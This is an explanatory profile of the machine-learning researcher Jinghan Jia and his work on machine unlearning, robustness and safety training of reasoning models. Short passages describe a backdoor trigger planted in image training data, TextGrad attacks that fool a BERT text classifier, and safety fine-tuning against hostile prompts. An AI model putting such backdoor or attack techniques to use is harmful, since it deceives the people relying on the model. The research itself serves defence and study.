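# Jinghan Jia: career and research on machine unlearning

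## Education, doctoral work, internships and latest position

Jinghan Jia is a machine-learning researcher who began a PhD in computer science at Michigan State University in August 2021. His main subject is machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned certain data. He co-led a 2023 paper about unlearning in image classifiers, led the work on two 2024 methods for language models called SOUL and WAGLE, and co-wrote a 2025 paper on the field in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. On his home page, Jia also lists adversarial robustness (keeping a model's outputs correct when someone deliberately alters its inputs), AI for program code, and training methods that don't use gradients.

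### What machine unlearning is

Suppose a company trains a face-recognition model on photographs from a million customers, and one customer later asks the company to delete her pictures. The company can easily erase the files, but removing their influence from the model is harder because training has spread it across millions of numerical weights. Her pictures are the forget set, the data whose influence must be removed. Everyone else's pictures are the retain set, on which the model should keep working as well as before.

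The clean solution is exact unlearning, which means discarding the model and training a new one from scratch on the retain set alone. Her pictures then play no part in the new model's training. But retraining takes a lot of computation, as Grimes, Abidi and colleagues (2024) note in *Gone but Not Forgotten*, and a company can't do it every time a customer makes a request. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing model's weights, aiming to get close to the retrained model with far less computation. Researchers judge an approximate method by how closely its results match those of retraining.

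The usual way to set up the adjustment is to minimise a sum of two losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

θ is the model's weights, D_f is the forget set and D_r is the retain set. The retain loss ℓ_r is the ordinary training error on the data to keep. The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model no longer fits the forget set. Its crudest version is the ordinary training error with the sign flipped, so each step makes the model worse on the customer's pictures. λ sets how much the company prioritises keeping over forgetting. If λ is near zero, the model may forget the customer but also lose most of its ability to recognise faces. The model still recognises her if λ is very large, because the weights barely change.

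*BLUR* (Reisizadeh et al., 2026), on which Jia is second author, calls this weighted sum the most popular formulation but argues that it often harms performance because the two losses conflict. The paper instead gives priority to forgetting. An inner problem minimises the forget loss, and an outer problem then preserves as much of the model's usefulness as possible.

Unlearning is less clear-cut for large language models. The customer's photographs make a definite list, but a developer who wants a language model to lose a kind of knowledge, such as dangerous chemistry, usually has no list of the documents it came from. *SOUL* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the aim of LLM unlearning as removing unwanted data influences and the abilities that came from them, while leaving everything outside that scope intact. Retraining from scratch is hardly practical at that scale, so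 the retrained model that serves as a standard in the face-recognition case is mostly unavailable.

### Education and the OPTML group

Jia completed a B.Eng. in computer science at the University of Science and Technology of China, in Hefei, between 2015 and 2019. The university gave him a scholarship for new students in 2015 and one for outstanding students in 2018. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists a 2018 internship in machine-learning engineering at Zoom. In August 2019 he began an M.S. in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Florida, where the engineering college awarded him achievement scholarships in 2019 and 2020. The 2023 CV lists May 2021 as the end of the master's degree, while his November 2024 CV lists July 2021.

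Jia was already working with his future supervisor, Sijia Liu, six months before his PhD began. They co-authored a preprint on reconstructing MRI scans that came out in February 2021, according to the dblp bibliography page *Jinghan Jia*.

Liu received his PhD from Syracuse University in 2016 and holds a Red Cedar Distinguished professorship at Michigan State, according to Michigan State University's *Sijia Liu*. His rank is associate professor, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Sijia Liu*. He runs the Optimization and Trustworthy Machine Learning (OPTML) group, which works on learning algorithms and their theory. Its long-term aims are AI systems that stay reliable outside the laboratory and training methods that cope with ever larger models and datasets. Unlearning belongs mainly to the first aim, though most of the group's tools for it come from optimization.

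### Internships at Amazon, ByteDance and IBM

Jia was an applied scientist intern at Amazon in Los Angeles from May to August 2023, working under Aram Galstyan. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*, Jia, Komma and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could rate the quality of conversations with chat assistants, since the automatic measures available at the time agreed poorly with human opinion.

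They tried two ways of getting a score from 1 to 5. In one, the model wrote its rating and they extracted the number from the text. In the other, they averaged the model's most likely ratings, weighted by their probabilities, so probabilities of 0.6 for a 4 and 0.4 for a 5 gave a score of 4.4. The paper concludes that larger models rate dialogues better, which slightly overstates its results. On Amazon's internal dialogues, with no examples in the prompt, the correlation with human ratings rose from −0.02 for the 7-billion-parameter version of the Falcon model to 0.41 for the 40-billion-parameter version, but Llama's stayed near zero from 7 to 30 billion parameters. Training a model to follow instructions made far more difference. At 13 billion parameters, Alpaca, which is Llama with that training added, had a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for Llama.

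Further training on dialogues that people had already rated raised the smaller Alpaca model's score from 0.47 to 0.61, and to 0.64 with a larger training set. But its micro-averaged F1 score, which measures how well a model sorts dialogues into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, fell from 0.69 to 0.65, and to 0.33 with the larger set. Putting sample dialogues in the prompt helped on some public collections but hurt on one whose conversations averaged about 27 turns, probably because the prompts grew too long for the model. The paper appeared in the industry track of NAACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing.

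From May to November 2024, Jia was a research intern at ByteDance in San Jose, California, under Xiaojun Xu. The project was a text watermark, a hidden signal that lets someone check later where a passage came from. In *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024) hide a string of ones and zeros by rewording the text. They train two small language models to paraphrase in slightly different ways, then use one to rewrite sentences that encode a one and the other for sentences that encode a zero. A classifier recovers the string by predicting which paraphraser wrote each sentence.

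Xu and colleagues report a detection AUC above 0.9999 with paraphrasers of 1.1 billion parameters. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen watermarked text a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Jia's CV gives a lower figure, 0.9993, but it dates from the month before the paper and may report an earlier version of the system. Both figures are close to perfect, though they measure only whether the system detects a watermark, which is easier than decoding every bit correctly. Xu and colleagues also found that the watermark remained detectable after they swapped words or paraphrased the sentences again, the obvious ways to remove it. Xu is first author, and the csauthors bibliography *Jinghan Jia* lists the paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

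Jia's November 2024 CV lists no internship at IBM, but he has since had one. According to the acknowledgment in *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025), the project began during his summer internship at IBM Research, with Nathalie Baracaldo as his mentor. The acknowledgment doesn't give the year, but it was almost certainly 2025, since he spent the two previous summers at Amazon and ByteDance and the experiments use models released in 2025.

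That paper is about safety training for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It does not involve unlearning. Reasoning models are more likely than ordinary chat models to respond harmfully to hostile questions. On AttaQ, a set of such questions with scores from 0 to 1 for harmlessness, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.35 on deception, while a chat model of the same size and architecture scored 0.91. The common remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples of safe reasoning. Jia and colleagues instead tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own reasoning and answer, a second model scores the whole response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

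To make the comparison fair, they used the same prompts for reinforcement learning as for their best supervised run, which used a dataset called STAR-1. The table gives the overall scores for the DeepSeek-derived model. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, and AIME24 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | AIME24 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
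| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.30 |
| Supervised, STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.88 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.53 |

Reinforcement learning scores highest in every column, but good supervised data had already produced most of the safety gain. The gain of about three points in mathematics amounts to roughly one problem in a thirty-problem contest. The claim that supervised training harms reasoning rests largely on results from two other datasets. Training on one of them lowered a second model, Qwen3-8B, from 74.22 to 60.05 on the same mathematics test. With STAR-1 the harm was slight, and on a test of graduate-level science Qwen3-8B did better after supervised training (59.79) than after reinforcement learning (58.33). Both safety tests reward a model for handling harmful requests well, but neither checks whether it has started refusing harmless ones. The paper acknowledges that it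 tested no models above 8 billion parameters and made no targeted attacks on the trained models.

Jia's other links to IBM, and his link to MIT, are through his supervisor and co-authors. Liu was on the research staff of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab from 2018 to 2020 and has been an affiliated professor there since 2021. The lab's *Sijia Liu* page also lists him as an affiliated principal investigator, and the lab helps fund the OPTML group. Baracaldo, of IBM Research, co-authored WAGLE in 2024, before the internship. Neither of Jia's CVs lists a degree or a job at MIT.

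### Tutorials, mentoring and awards

Jia's 2024 CV lists two conference tutorials, one on the robustness of foundation models at NeurIPS 2022 and one on unlearning in computer vision at CVPR 2024. According to the older CV, he contributed code demonstrations to the NeurIPS tutorial. He has also given an invited talk on LLM unlearning at the University of Minnesota, and he was student chair of a workshop on adversarial machine learning at ICML 2023.

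Jia lists two students he mentored. Hui Li, then an undergraduate, worked with him from May to October 2022 and became first author of a 2023 paper on making MRI reconstruction more robust. Chongyu Fan, a PhD student at Michigan State, worked with him from May to October 2024 on a simpler unlearning method for language models. Fan later led a 2025 paper, with Jia as second author, on relearning, in which a model regains removed knowledge after a little further training.

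In the November 2024 CV, Jia reported 18 papers at leading venues, nine of them as first author, and 343 Google Scholar citations. The csauthors bibliography later listed at least 37 papers from 2021 to 2025, but the two counts are not comparable because csauthors lists some preprints separately from their published versions.

NeurIPS gave Jia a Scholar Award in 2023. His most substantial honour is first place in the 2025–26 Fitch H. Beach Award for Outstanding Doctoral Research, which he won in 2026. Michigan State University's *College recognizes excellence in doctoral research, graduate achievement and research communication* describes it as the most prestigious research competition in the College of Engineering. Each department nominates one doctoral student, and the judges review the nominees' academic and professional records and hear them present their research. Eight students received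 the award that year, and Jia placed ahead of a chemical engineer and a biosystems engineer. The contest rewards a strong overall record and a clear talk to people from other fields, so winning it is weak evidence of how specialists rate any one of his methods. Yihua Zhang, another member of Liu's group and a frequent co-author of Jia's, won first place the year before.

### The Anthropic fellowship and the latest record

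The OPTML Group congratulated Jia on 22 November 2025 on his selection for the Anthropic Fellows Program for AI Safety Research, according to a news item in a copy of the group's website. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, launched the programme as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would work full-time on safety research for six months with funding and a mentor from the company. For a later round, with applications due in January 2026, Anthropic offered four months and expected fellows to work mainly with outside tools such as open-source models. Jia's selection came between those two announcements, and the length of his fellowship, his mentor and his project are undocumented.

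The last dated record of his position is from 30 April 2026, when Michigan State University honoured him at an award ceremony as a doctoral student in computer science and engineering, with Liu as his advisor. There is no record of a thesis defence, graduation or new job since then. His home page still lists him as a third-year student, although its newest item dates from December 2024, when he was already in his fourth year.

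## From robustness research to unlearning in image classifiers

Most of Jia's papers from 2021 to 2023 are about adversarial robustness. In April 2023 he and his co-authors released their first paper on unlearning. They found that unlearning works better after pruning, which sets most of a model's weights to zero.

### Robustness of MRI scans, code models and text classifiers

Hospitals can shorten slow MRI scans by taking perhaps a quarter of the usual measurements and having software reconstruct the image. By 2020 researchers had shown that an invisible change to the input can make neural networks reconstruct badly distorted images. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether older methods, which use no neural network, have the same weakness. They changed each point of the rough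 input image by at most 1/255 of its peak value, and all three conventional methods visibly failed. Jia, then at the University of Florida, was one of three equal first authors. The result suggests that part of the problem lies in reconstructing an image from so few measurements, whatever the software. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), a review, reported that there was still no conclusive evidence that neural networks are more sensitive than classical methods.

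Jia led the next MRI study, *On the Robustness of deep learning-based MRI Reconstruction to image transformations* (2022), with Hong and colleagues. They found that a reconstruction network also fails when someone rotates its input or cuts out a patch. They call such changes tiny, although the rotation was 180 degrees. To address these failures, they trained the network on transformed and attacked images as well as ordinary ones. This lowered the reconstruction error from 0.68 to 0.02 on transformed images and from 0.50 to 0.006 on attacked ones. But the error on ordinary scans more than doubled, from 0.0013 to 0.0030.

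In *SMUG*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2023) tried randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the outputs. Hui Li, the undergraduate Jia mentored, was first author. Their network reconstructs an image in eight rounds. Smoothing the noise-removal step in every round raised image quality under attack by 3.87 decibels, compared with 0.78 for smoothing the whole process at once, but lowered quality on clean scans by 0.34 decibels.

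Jia and Shashank Srikant of MIT were equal first authors of *CLAWSAT* (2022), which looked for a way to make models of program code resist misleading edits without losing accuracy. For example, renaming a variable from "sum" to "test" doesn't change what a program does, but it can mislead a model that has to summarise the program. Jia, Srikant and colleagues first train a model to represent a program, a randomly altered copy and a worst-case altered copy in similar ways. They then train it for a particular task, generating new attacks once per pass through the data instead of at every step, so that the second stage doesn't undo the first.

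CLAWSAT scored 42.12 out of 100 on summarising Python code, compared with 36.28 for ContraCode, the best earlier method. With one adversarial change to each program, the scores were 40.70 and 28.97. The gains were much smaller in other tests, and under half a point on spotting duplicate Java code.

Jia co-authored *TextGrad* (2022), a paper led by Bairu Hou on attacking text classifiers. Attacks on image models use gradients, which show how to adjust each pixel to do the most damage. Text is harder to attack because a word can't be adjusted slightly, only swapped for another. *TextGrad* gives every possible swap a probability, uses gradients to adjust the probabilities, and then draws swaps from them. By changing up to a quarter of the words in a film review, it fooled BERT, a standard classifier, 93.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the best rival attack. Training on TextGrad's attacks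 raised the classifier's average accuracy under attack from 15.5% to 41.3%, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 93.1% to 80.4%.

Unlearning has a similar trade-off between forgetting some data and staying accurate on the rest. Jia's publication record shows that he changed subject but not why. In October 2023 he listed unlearning ahead of adversarial learning among his research topics. By November 2024 he had dropped adversarial learning from the research focus on his CV, though his home page still includes robustness.

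### Why approximate unlearning falls short

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, set out to bring approximate unlearning closer to retraining. Jia and Jiancheng Liu were equal first authors, and NeurIPS 2023 selected the paper as a spotlight. They worked with four existing methods:

- **Fine-tuning** trains the model a little longer on the retain set, in the hope that it will forget the rest.
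- **Gradient ascent** applies the sign-flipped training error to the forget set alone.
- **Fisher forgetting** adds random noise to the weights, using their importance to the retain set to decide how much each receives.
- **Influence unlearning** uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights would have differed without the forget set, then shifts them by that amount.

Fine-tuning on the retain set takes little compute but removes little of the forget data's influence, because the model already fits the retain set almost perfectly and more training barely changes the weights. Gradient ascent removes more of that influence but doesn't use the retain set, so it can damage what the model should keep. Some methods also need careful tuning for each model and dataset, and a method that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

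### Pruning before unlearning

Jia and colleagues propose "prune first, then unlearn". Their default is one-shot magnitude pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, up to a chosen share such as 95%. Large networks usually have so many spare weights that most can be removed with little effect on accuracy. Any of the four unlearning methods can then work on the remaining weights.

Repeated rounds of pruning and training gave the most accurate sparse models but didn't help unlearning. Jia and colleagues argue that this is because the procedure relies heavily on the training data, including the images to forget, so those images influence which weights are kept. One-shot pruning depends much less on those images and takes less computation.

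Their theoretical argument covers gradient ascent when it removes a single training example. During training, an example moves the weights directly through its own gradient. It also has an indirect effect, because every later gradient then starts from slightly different weights. Gradient ascent reverses the direct effect but leaves the indirect one. The leftover error e(m) is the distance between the unlearned weights and the retrained ones, and it has this bound:

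$$e(\mathbf{m}) = \mathcal{O}\left(\eta^2\, t\, \lVert \mathbf{m}\odot(\theta_t-\theta_0)\rVert_2\, \sigma(\mathbf{m})\right)$$

- **m** is the pruning mask, with a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight removed. The symbol ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so removed weights drop out.
- **η** is the learning rate, the size of each training step. Because it is squared, halving it cuts the bound to a quarter if nothing else changes.
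- **t** is the number of training steps. With more steps, an example has more later gradients to affect.
- **‖m ⊙ (θ_t − θ_0)‖₂** is how far the kept weights moved between the start and end of training.
- **σ(m)** is the sharpest curvature of the loss among the kept weights. Where the loss curves sharply, a small shift in the weights changes later gradients a lot.

Pruning affects the last two terms. Suppose a model has 100 weights and each moved by 0.1 during training. The distance is √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. If pruning keeps only five weights, the distance is √(5 × 0.1²), or about 0.22, so the bound falls by 78% even if the curvature stays the same.

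That example favors pruning, since the remaining weights may move further to compensate for the removed ones. Jia and colleagues write that the error falls as sparsity rises, but their formula shows only that the upper bound on the error falls. They also drop the higher-order terms in η to derive it. The bound therefore gives a reason to expect pruning to help, but experiments are needed to confirm it.

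### Unlearning with a sparsity penalty

The paper's other method combines the two steps. It starts from the ordinary dense model, meaning one that nobody has pruned, and adds a penalty to fine-tuning:

$$\theta_u = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_u(\theta;\theta_o, D_r) + \gamma \lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

Here θ_o is the original model, L_u is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the retain set D_r, and ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. The penalty pushes weights towards zero unless they help keep the loss on the retain set low. The method doesn't require a sparsity level to be chosen in advance, and it doesn't force any weight to be exactly zero.

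γ sets the strength of the penalty. Jia and colleagues got the best results by starting with a strong penalty and weakening it steadily. When they removed a random tenth of the training images, this schedule gave a test accuracy of 91.26%, compared with 87.30% for a constant penalty and 94.42% for retraining.

### The main experiment

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 95% of its weights pruned. In one task the model had to forget a whole class, and in the other a random 10% of the training images. Jia and colleagues used five measures:

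- **Unlearning accuracy** is the share of the forget set that the model now classifies wrongly.
- **Membership-inference efficacy** comes from a simulated attack, which uses the model's confidence in an image to guess whether the image was in the training data. The score is the share of the forget set that the attack classes as never used in training.
- **Remaining accuracy** is the model's accuracy on the retain set.
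- **Test accuracy** is its accuracy on new images, leaving out the forgotten class when there is one.
- **Run time** is the computing time in minutes.

For the first four, the target is the retrained model's score rather than the highest possible score. When the forget set is an entire class, the retrained model has never been trained on that class and gets all of its images wrong, so the target for unlearning accuracy is 100%. But when the forget set is a random tenth of the images, the retrained model gets only 5.41% of that set wrong, because it was trained on similar images. A much higher score in this case would mean that unlearning had damaged the model.

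The table shows the results for fine-tuning when the model had to forget a whole class.

| Measure (%) | Dense, retrained | Dense, fine-tuned | Pruned, retrained | Pruned, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning accuracy | 100.00 | 22.53 | 100.00 | 73.64 |
| Membership-inference efficacy | 100.00 | 75.00 | 100.00 | 83.02 |
| Remaining accuracy | 100.00 | 99.87 | 99.99 | 99.87 |
| Test accuracy | 94.83 | 94.31 | 91.80 | 94.32 |

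After fine-tuning, the dense model still recognised about 77% of the images it was supposed to forget. Pruning the model before fine-tuning reduced that to about 26%, with no loss of accuracy on other images. The gain in membership-inference efficacy is less certain, because the scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points across trials. The average of the four gaps between the fine-tuned and retrained models was 25.78 points for the dense model and 11.50 for the pruned one.

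Fine-tuning took 2.52 minutes and retraining took 43.23. The paper gives a single run time for both dense and pruned models, so the figure apparently excludes the time spent pruning. A company that prunes its model once and then handles many deletion requests could spread that time across them, but for a single request the saving would be smaller.

The average gaps for all four methods, in percentage points, were:

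| Method | One class, dense | One class, pruned | Random 10%, dense | Random 10%, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 25.78 | 11.50 | 2.74 | 1.92 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.12 | 6.41 | 4.26 | 3.05 |
| Fisher forgetting | 5.32 | 1.98 | 5.08 | 4.50 |
| Influence unlearning | 5.41 | 1.10 | 4.07 | 3.08 |

Pruning narrowed the gap in every case, which is good evidence that it helps, but how much it helps depends heavily on the network. The 51-point rise in unlearning accuracy for fine-tuning on ResNet-18 was the largest in the paper. On the same photographs, the rise was only 7 points with VGG-16 and 8 points with the larger ResNet-50.

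For unlearning by fine-tuning, the sparsity penalty worked better than pruning first. On the task of forgetting one CIFAR-10 class, it reached 100% unlearning accuracy and 93.40% test accuracy in 2.53 minutes. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, it reached 99.85% unlearning accuracy in 2.87 hours, while retraining took 26.18 hours. Its remaining accuracy on ImageNet was 68.07%, about four points below the retrained model's.

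Random images were harder to forget on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The retrained model misclassified 24.76% of the forget set, compared with only 0.78% for plain fine-tuning and 20.77% for fine-tuning with the penalty. The gap was wider in the simulated attack, where the score was 36.80% with the penalty and 49.80% for retraining. So the model fine-tuned with the penalty still held detectable traces of the images, even though its error rate was close to the retrained model's.

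Jia and colleagues also used unlearning for purposes other than privacy. They trained a model on data in which 10% of the images had a hidden trigger, a small patch that made the model give a chosen wrong answer. Unlearning those images weakened the trigger's effect, especially in models with at least 90% sparsity. They also removed up to 300 unhelpful ImageNet classes before adapting a model to recognise pet breeds. Accuracy rose only from 85.70% to 86.26%, but the penalty method took about half as long as retraining.

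### What the results left open

All these experiments used image classifiers, a known forget set and a retrained model for comparison. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they had no formal guarantee for the sparsity penalty and hadn't tested their methods on language models. They also relied on one fairly simple membership attack, and a stronger one might find traces that it missed.

Language models made several of these limits worse. Without a definite forget set or a retrained model to supply target scores, it is hard to tell whether a language model has forgotten too little or too much. Checking is also harder because a language model can reveal the same fact in many wordings, while a classifier gives one label per image.

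The idea of focusing on individual weights was easier to extend to other kinds of models. *SalUn*, by Fan, Liu and colleagues in the same group, used gradients to select which weights to change in both image classifiers and image generators. Jia later worked on weight selection for language models in *WAGLE*.

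## Unlearning in language models: the choice of optimizer and of weights

Jia led two papers on unlearning in language models in 2024. SOUL changes the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. WAGLE restricts the updates to a chosen part of the model's weights. Neither introduces a new loss function, so both can work with losses that other researchers designed. Jia also co-authored SimNPO and BLUR, which change the objective.

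### How researchers test forgetting in a language model

For large language models, there is usually neither a retrained model to compare with nor a full list of documents to forget. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *WAGLE* that it is also hard to decide exactly what the model should forget. A model that should forget how to make a pathogen still needs ordinary biology, and there is no agreed line between the two.

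Researchers therefore use test tasks that avoid some of these problems:

- **TOFU** consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 5% or 10%. Only this short training run has to be repeated to get a retrained model, which makes the comparison affordable.
- **MUSE** does much the same with news articles and the Harry Potter books.
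- **WMDP** asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. It has no retrained model, so the target is about 25%, the score from guessing among four options. A general exam called MMLU shows how much other knowledge the model has kept.
- **Who's Harry Potter** gives the model passages from the books to continue and measures how closely its text matches the original.

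### Forget losses and how they fail

The simplest forget loss is gradient ascent:

$$\ell_{GA} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. Minimising the loss makes the answer less likely, but the logarithm has no lower limit. Cutting the probability from 1% to 0.1% lowers the loss as much as cutting it from 10% to 1%. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer, which damages its other abilities. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to remove 5% of the TOFU authors from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the model's score for general usefulness fell from 0.62 to zero.

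Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds the retain loss to gradient ascent. This slows the damage, but the forget loss still has no limit. Preference optimization (PO) instead trains the model to respond to questions about the data to be forgotten with a refusal such as "I don't know". This loss has a limit, but the model may learn to withhold the answer without forgetting it.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed a loss (NPO) that weakens as forgetting proceeds:

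$$\ell_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

π_ref is the probability under the original model, and β controls how quickly the loss weakens. The loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, the factor is about 0.18 once the probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value. Zhang and colleagues report that NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when forgetting half of TOFU, while earlier methods already struggled with a tenth.

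NPO can still greatly reduce the model's general ability, and the unlearned model often produces nonsense. When Jia's group asked one NPO-trained model for an invented author's date of birth, it repeated the word "Rom".

### SOUL: repeating a curvature-based update

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SOUL*, started from influence unlearning, one of the four methods in the 2023 sparsity paper. It imagines giving every training example a weight of 1 and then lowering the weights of the forget set to 0. A linear approximation estimates where the trained model would end up:

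$$\theta_{MU} \approx \theta_o + H^{-1} g_f$$

θ_o is the original model, θ_MU is the estimate of the retrained one, and g_f is the gradient of the training loss on the forget set. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in every direction. Jia and colleagues noticed that this has the same form as Newton's method, a standard way to minimise a function:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t H_t^{-1} g_t$$

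The sign differs because influence unlearning increases the loss on the forget set, while Newton's method minimizes loss. Newton's method also differs by taking many steps, with learning rate η_t, and recalculating the gradient and curvature at each one.

Repetition matters because the linear approximation is reliable only near the original model. Forgetting 20 authors may require a large change, and a single step leaves all of the approximation's error uncorrected. With many small steps, later updates can correct earlier ones. In tests on TOFU, one-shot influence unlearning did not make the model forget enough.

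In this illustrative example, which is not a result from the paper, raising either of two weights, A or B, by 1 increases the error on the forget set by 2. The retain loss is at its minimum, with a curvature of 100 along A and 1 along B, so moving a weight by d raises the retain loss by half that weight's curvature times d². The plain step uses a learning rate of 0.1. The scaled step divides each gradient by the corresponding curvature and uses a learning rate of 0.2.

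| Step | Change in A | Change in B | Added forget error | Added retain error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 2.02 |
| Curvature-scaled | 0.004 | 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

Both steps produce about the same amount of forgetting, but the scaled step does about 1/25 as much damage because it barely changes the weight that the retain set depends on.

A full Hessian is out of reach for a language model. With 7 billion weights it would have about 49 billion billion entries. SOUL therefore uses Sophia, an existing optimizer that keeps only one curvature estimate per weight:

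$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t \mp \eta_t\,\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{m_t}{\max\{\gamma h_t, \epsilon\}},\, 1\right)$$

m_t is a running average of the gradient and h_t is a running average of the curvature estimates. γ scales the curvature, and ε prevents division by zero. The update subtracts for data to keep and adds for data to forget. Clipping limits the scaled gradient to between −1 and 1, so no weight can move further than the learning rate in one step. Without it, a curvature estimate near zero would send a weight flying. In the example above, with γ = 1, clipping would halve B's move to 0.2.

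In practice, SOUL estimates curvature only roughly, by squaring each weight's gradient at every step, which takes almost no computation. AdamW, the first-order optimizer in the comparison, also tracks squared gradients and divides by their square root. The two optimizers are therefore more similar than the labels "first-order" and "second-order" suggest, and the experiments don't isolate curvature as the cause of SOUL's gains.

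### What SOUL gained

Jia and colleagues presented SOUL at EMNLP 2024, a leading conference on language processing. The main test used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 400 questions about 20 authors, a tenth of the TOFU dataset. The attack column gives the AUC of an attack that tries to detect whether a text was in the training data.

| Loss and optimizer | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Accuracy on real authors (%) | Attack AUC |
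|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.25 | 85.75 | 89.00 | 0.79 |
| GradDiff, AdamW | 72.75 | 76.50 | 71.00 | 0.76 |
| GradDiff, SOUL | 10.25 | 72.25 | 78.00 | 0.22 |
| PO, AdamW | 37.00 | 82.75 | 90.00 | 0.79 |
| PO, SOUL | 28.75 | 82.75 | 90.00 | 0.79 |
| NPO, AdamW | 16.00 | 80.75 | 85.00 | 0.31 |
| NPO, SOUL | 16.00 | 81.25 | 89.00 | 0.23 |

SOUL helped most with GradDiff, the weakest loss, and moderately with PO. With NPO, it did not change forget accuracy but preserved slightly more knowledge of real authors. With PO, the model refused more questions, but the attacks detected its training data as easily as before.

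SOUL added little running time. GradDiff took 30 minutes with either optimizer, and NPO took 35 minutes with SOUL and 32 with AdamW. Jia and colleagues tuned the learning rate and λ, the weight on the retain loss, separately for each method. For GradDiff they chose a λ of 0.3 with AdamW and 2 with SOUL, so the methods compared in the table differ in more than the optimizer.

On the Harry Potter task, SOUL reduced overlap with the books more than AdamW did for all three losses. With NPO, for example, the BLEU score, which measures matching word sequences on a scale of 0 to 100, was 0.40 with AdamW and 0.18 with SOUL. But the score was only 3.50 before unlearning, so AdamW also removed most of the overlap.

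A bigger problem is that the paper treats lower scores on the forget set as always better. A retrained model still gets some questions about unfamiliar authors partly right. In Fan and colleagues' test with 5% of TOFU, the retrained model's answers had a word-overlap score of 0.39 with the correct ones. SOUL with GradDiff scored 0.02 on the 10% task, and one of its sample answers was a row of brackets. The attack scores have a similar problem. An AUC of 0.5 means the attacker is guessing, while 0.22 means the forgotten texts look unusually unfamiliar, which an attacker could use to pick them out.

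SOUL's "forget quality" score doesn't detect this either. It rises as the model's behaviour on the forget set becomes easier to distinguish from that on the retain set, whereas the standard TOFU score measures whether the unlearned model can be distinguished from a retrained one. A model that writes gibberish about the forgotten authors can therefore get the maximum score on SOUL's version. The results are good evidence that SOUL suppresses answers more strongly than AdamW, but weaker evidence that it comes closer to matching a retrained model.

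### WAGLE: choosing which weights to change

The 2023 sparsity paper had shown that pruning helps unlearning in image classifiers, but the same approach didn't work directly in language models. When Jia and colleagues used a standard pruning method to choose which of a language model's weights NPO could update, forgetting got sharply worse as they excluded more weights. Pruning scores weights by their general usefulness, without using the forget set, so it can exclude weights that have to change for the model to unlearn.

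WAGLE, which appeared at NeurIPS 2024, scores each weight against both sets. Suppose someone changes one weight slightly and the rest of the model readjusts to stay as good as possible on the retain set. The score estimates how much the forget loss would change. This is a two-level problem:

$$\ell_f(\epsilon\odot\theta^*(\epsilon)) - \ell_f(\theta_o), \qquad \theta^*(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\, \ell_r(\epsilon\odot\theta)$$

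ε contains one multiplier per weight, all equal to 1 in the original model. Setting the multiplier for one weight to 1.01 makes that weight 1% larger. The right-hand side finds the model that best fits the retain set under those multipliers, and the left-hand side measures what happened to forgetting.

Solving this separately for billions of weights is impossible. Jia and colleagues instead use a linear approximation for small changes, and they assume that the retain loss has the same curvature, γ, along every weight. That leaves a score they can calculate from two gradients:

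$$S_i \propto \theta_i\, g_{f,i} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\, g_{r,i}\, g_{f,i}$$

- **θ_i g_{f,i}** is the weight's value times the slope of the forget loss. It estimates the direct effect on forgetting of making the weight slightly larger or smaller.
- **g_{r,i} g_{f,i} / γ** multiplies the slopes of the retain and forget losses. It corrects for the readjustment that protects the retain set, and it is large only when the weight strongly affects both losses.
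- **γ** sets the balance. A small value gives the correction more influence.

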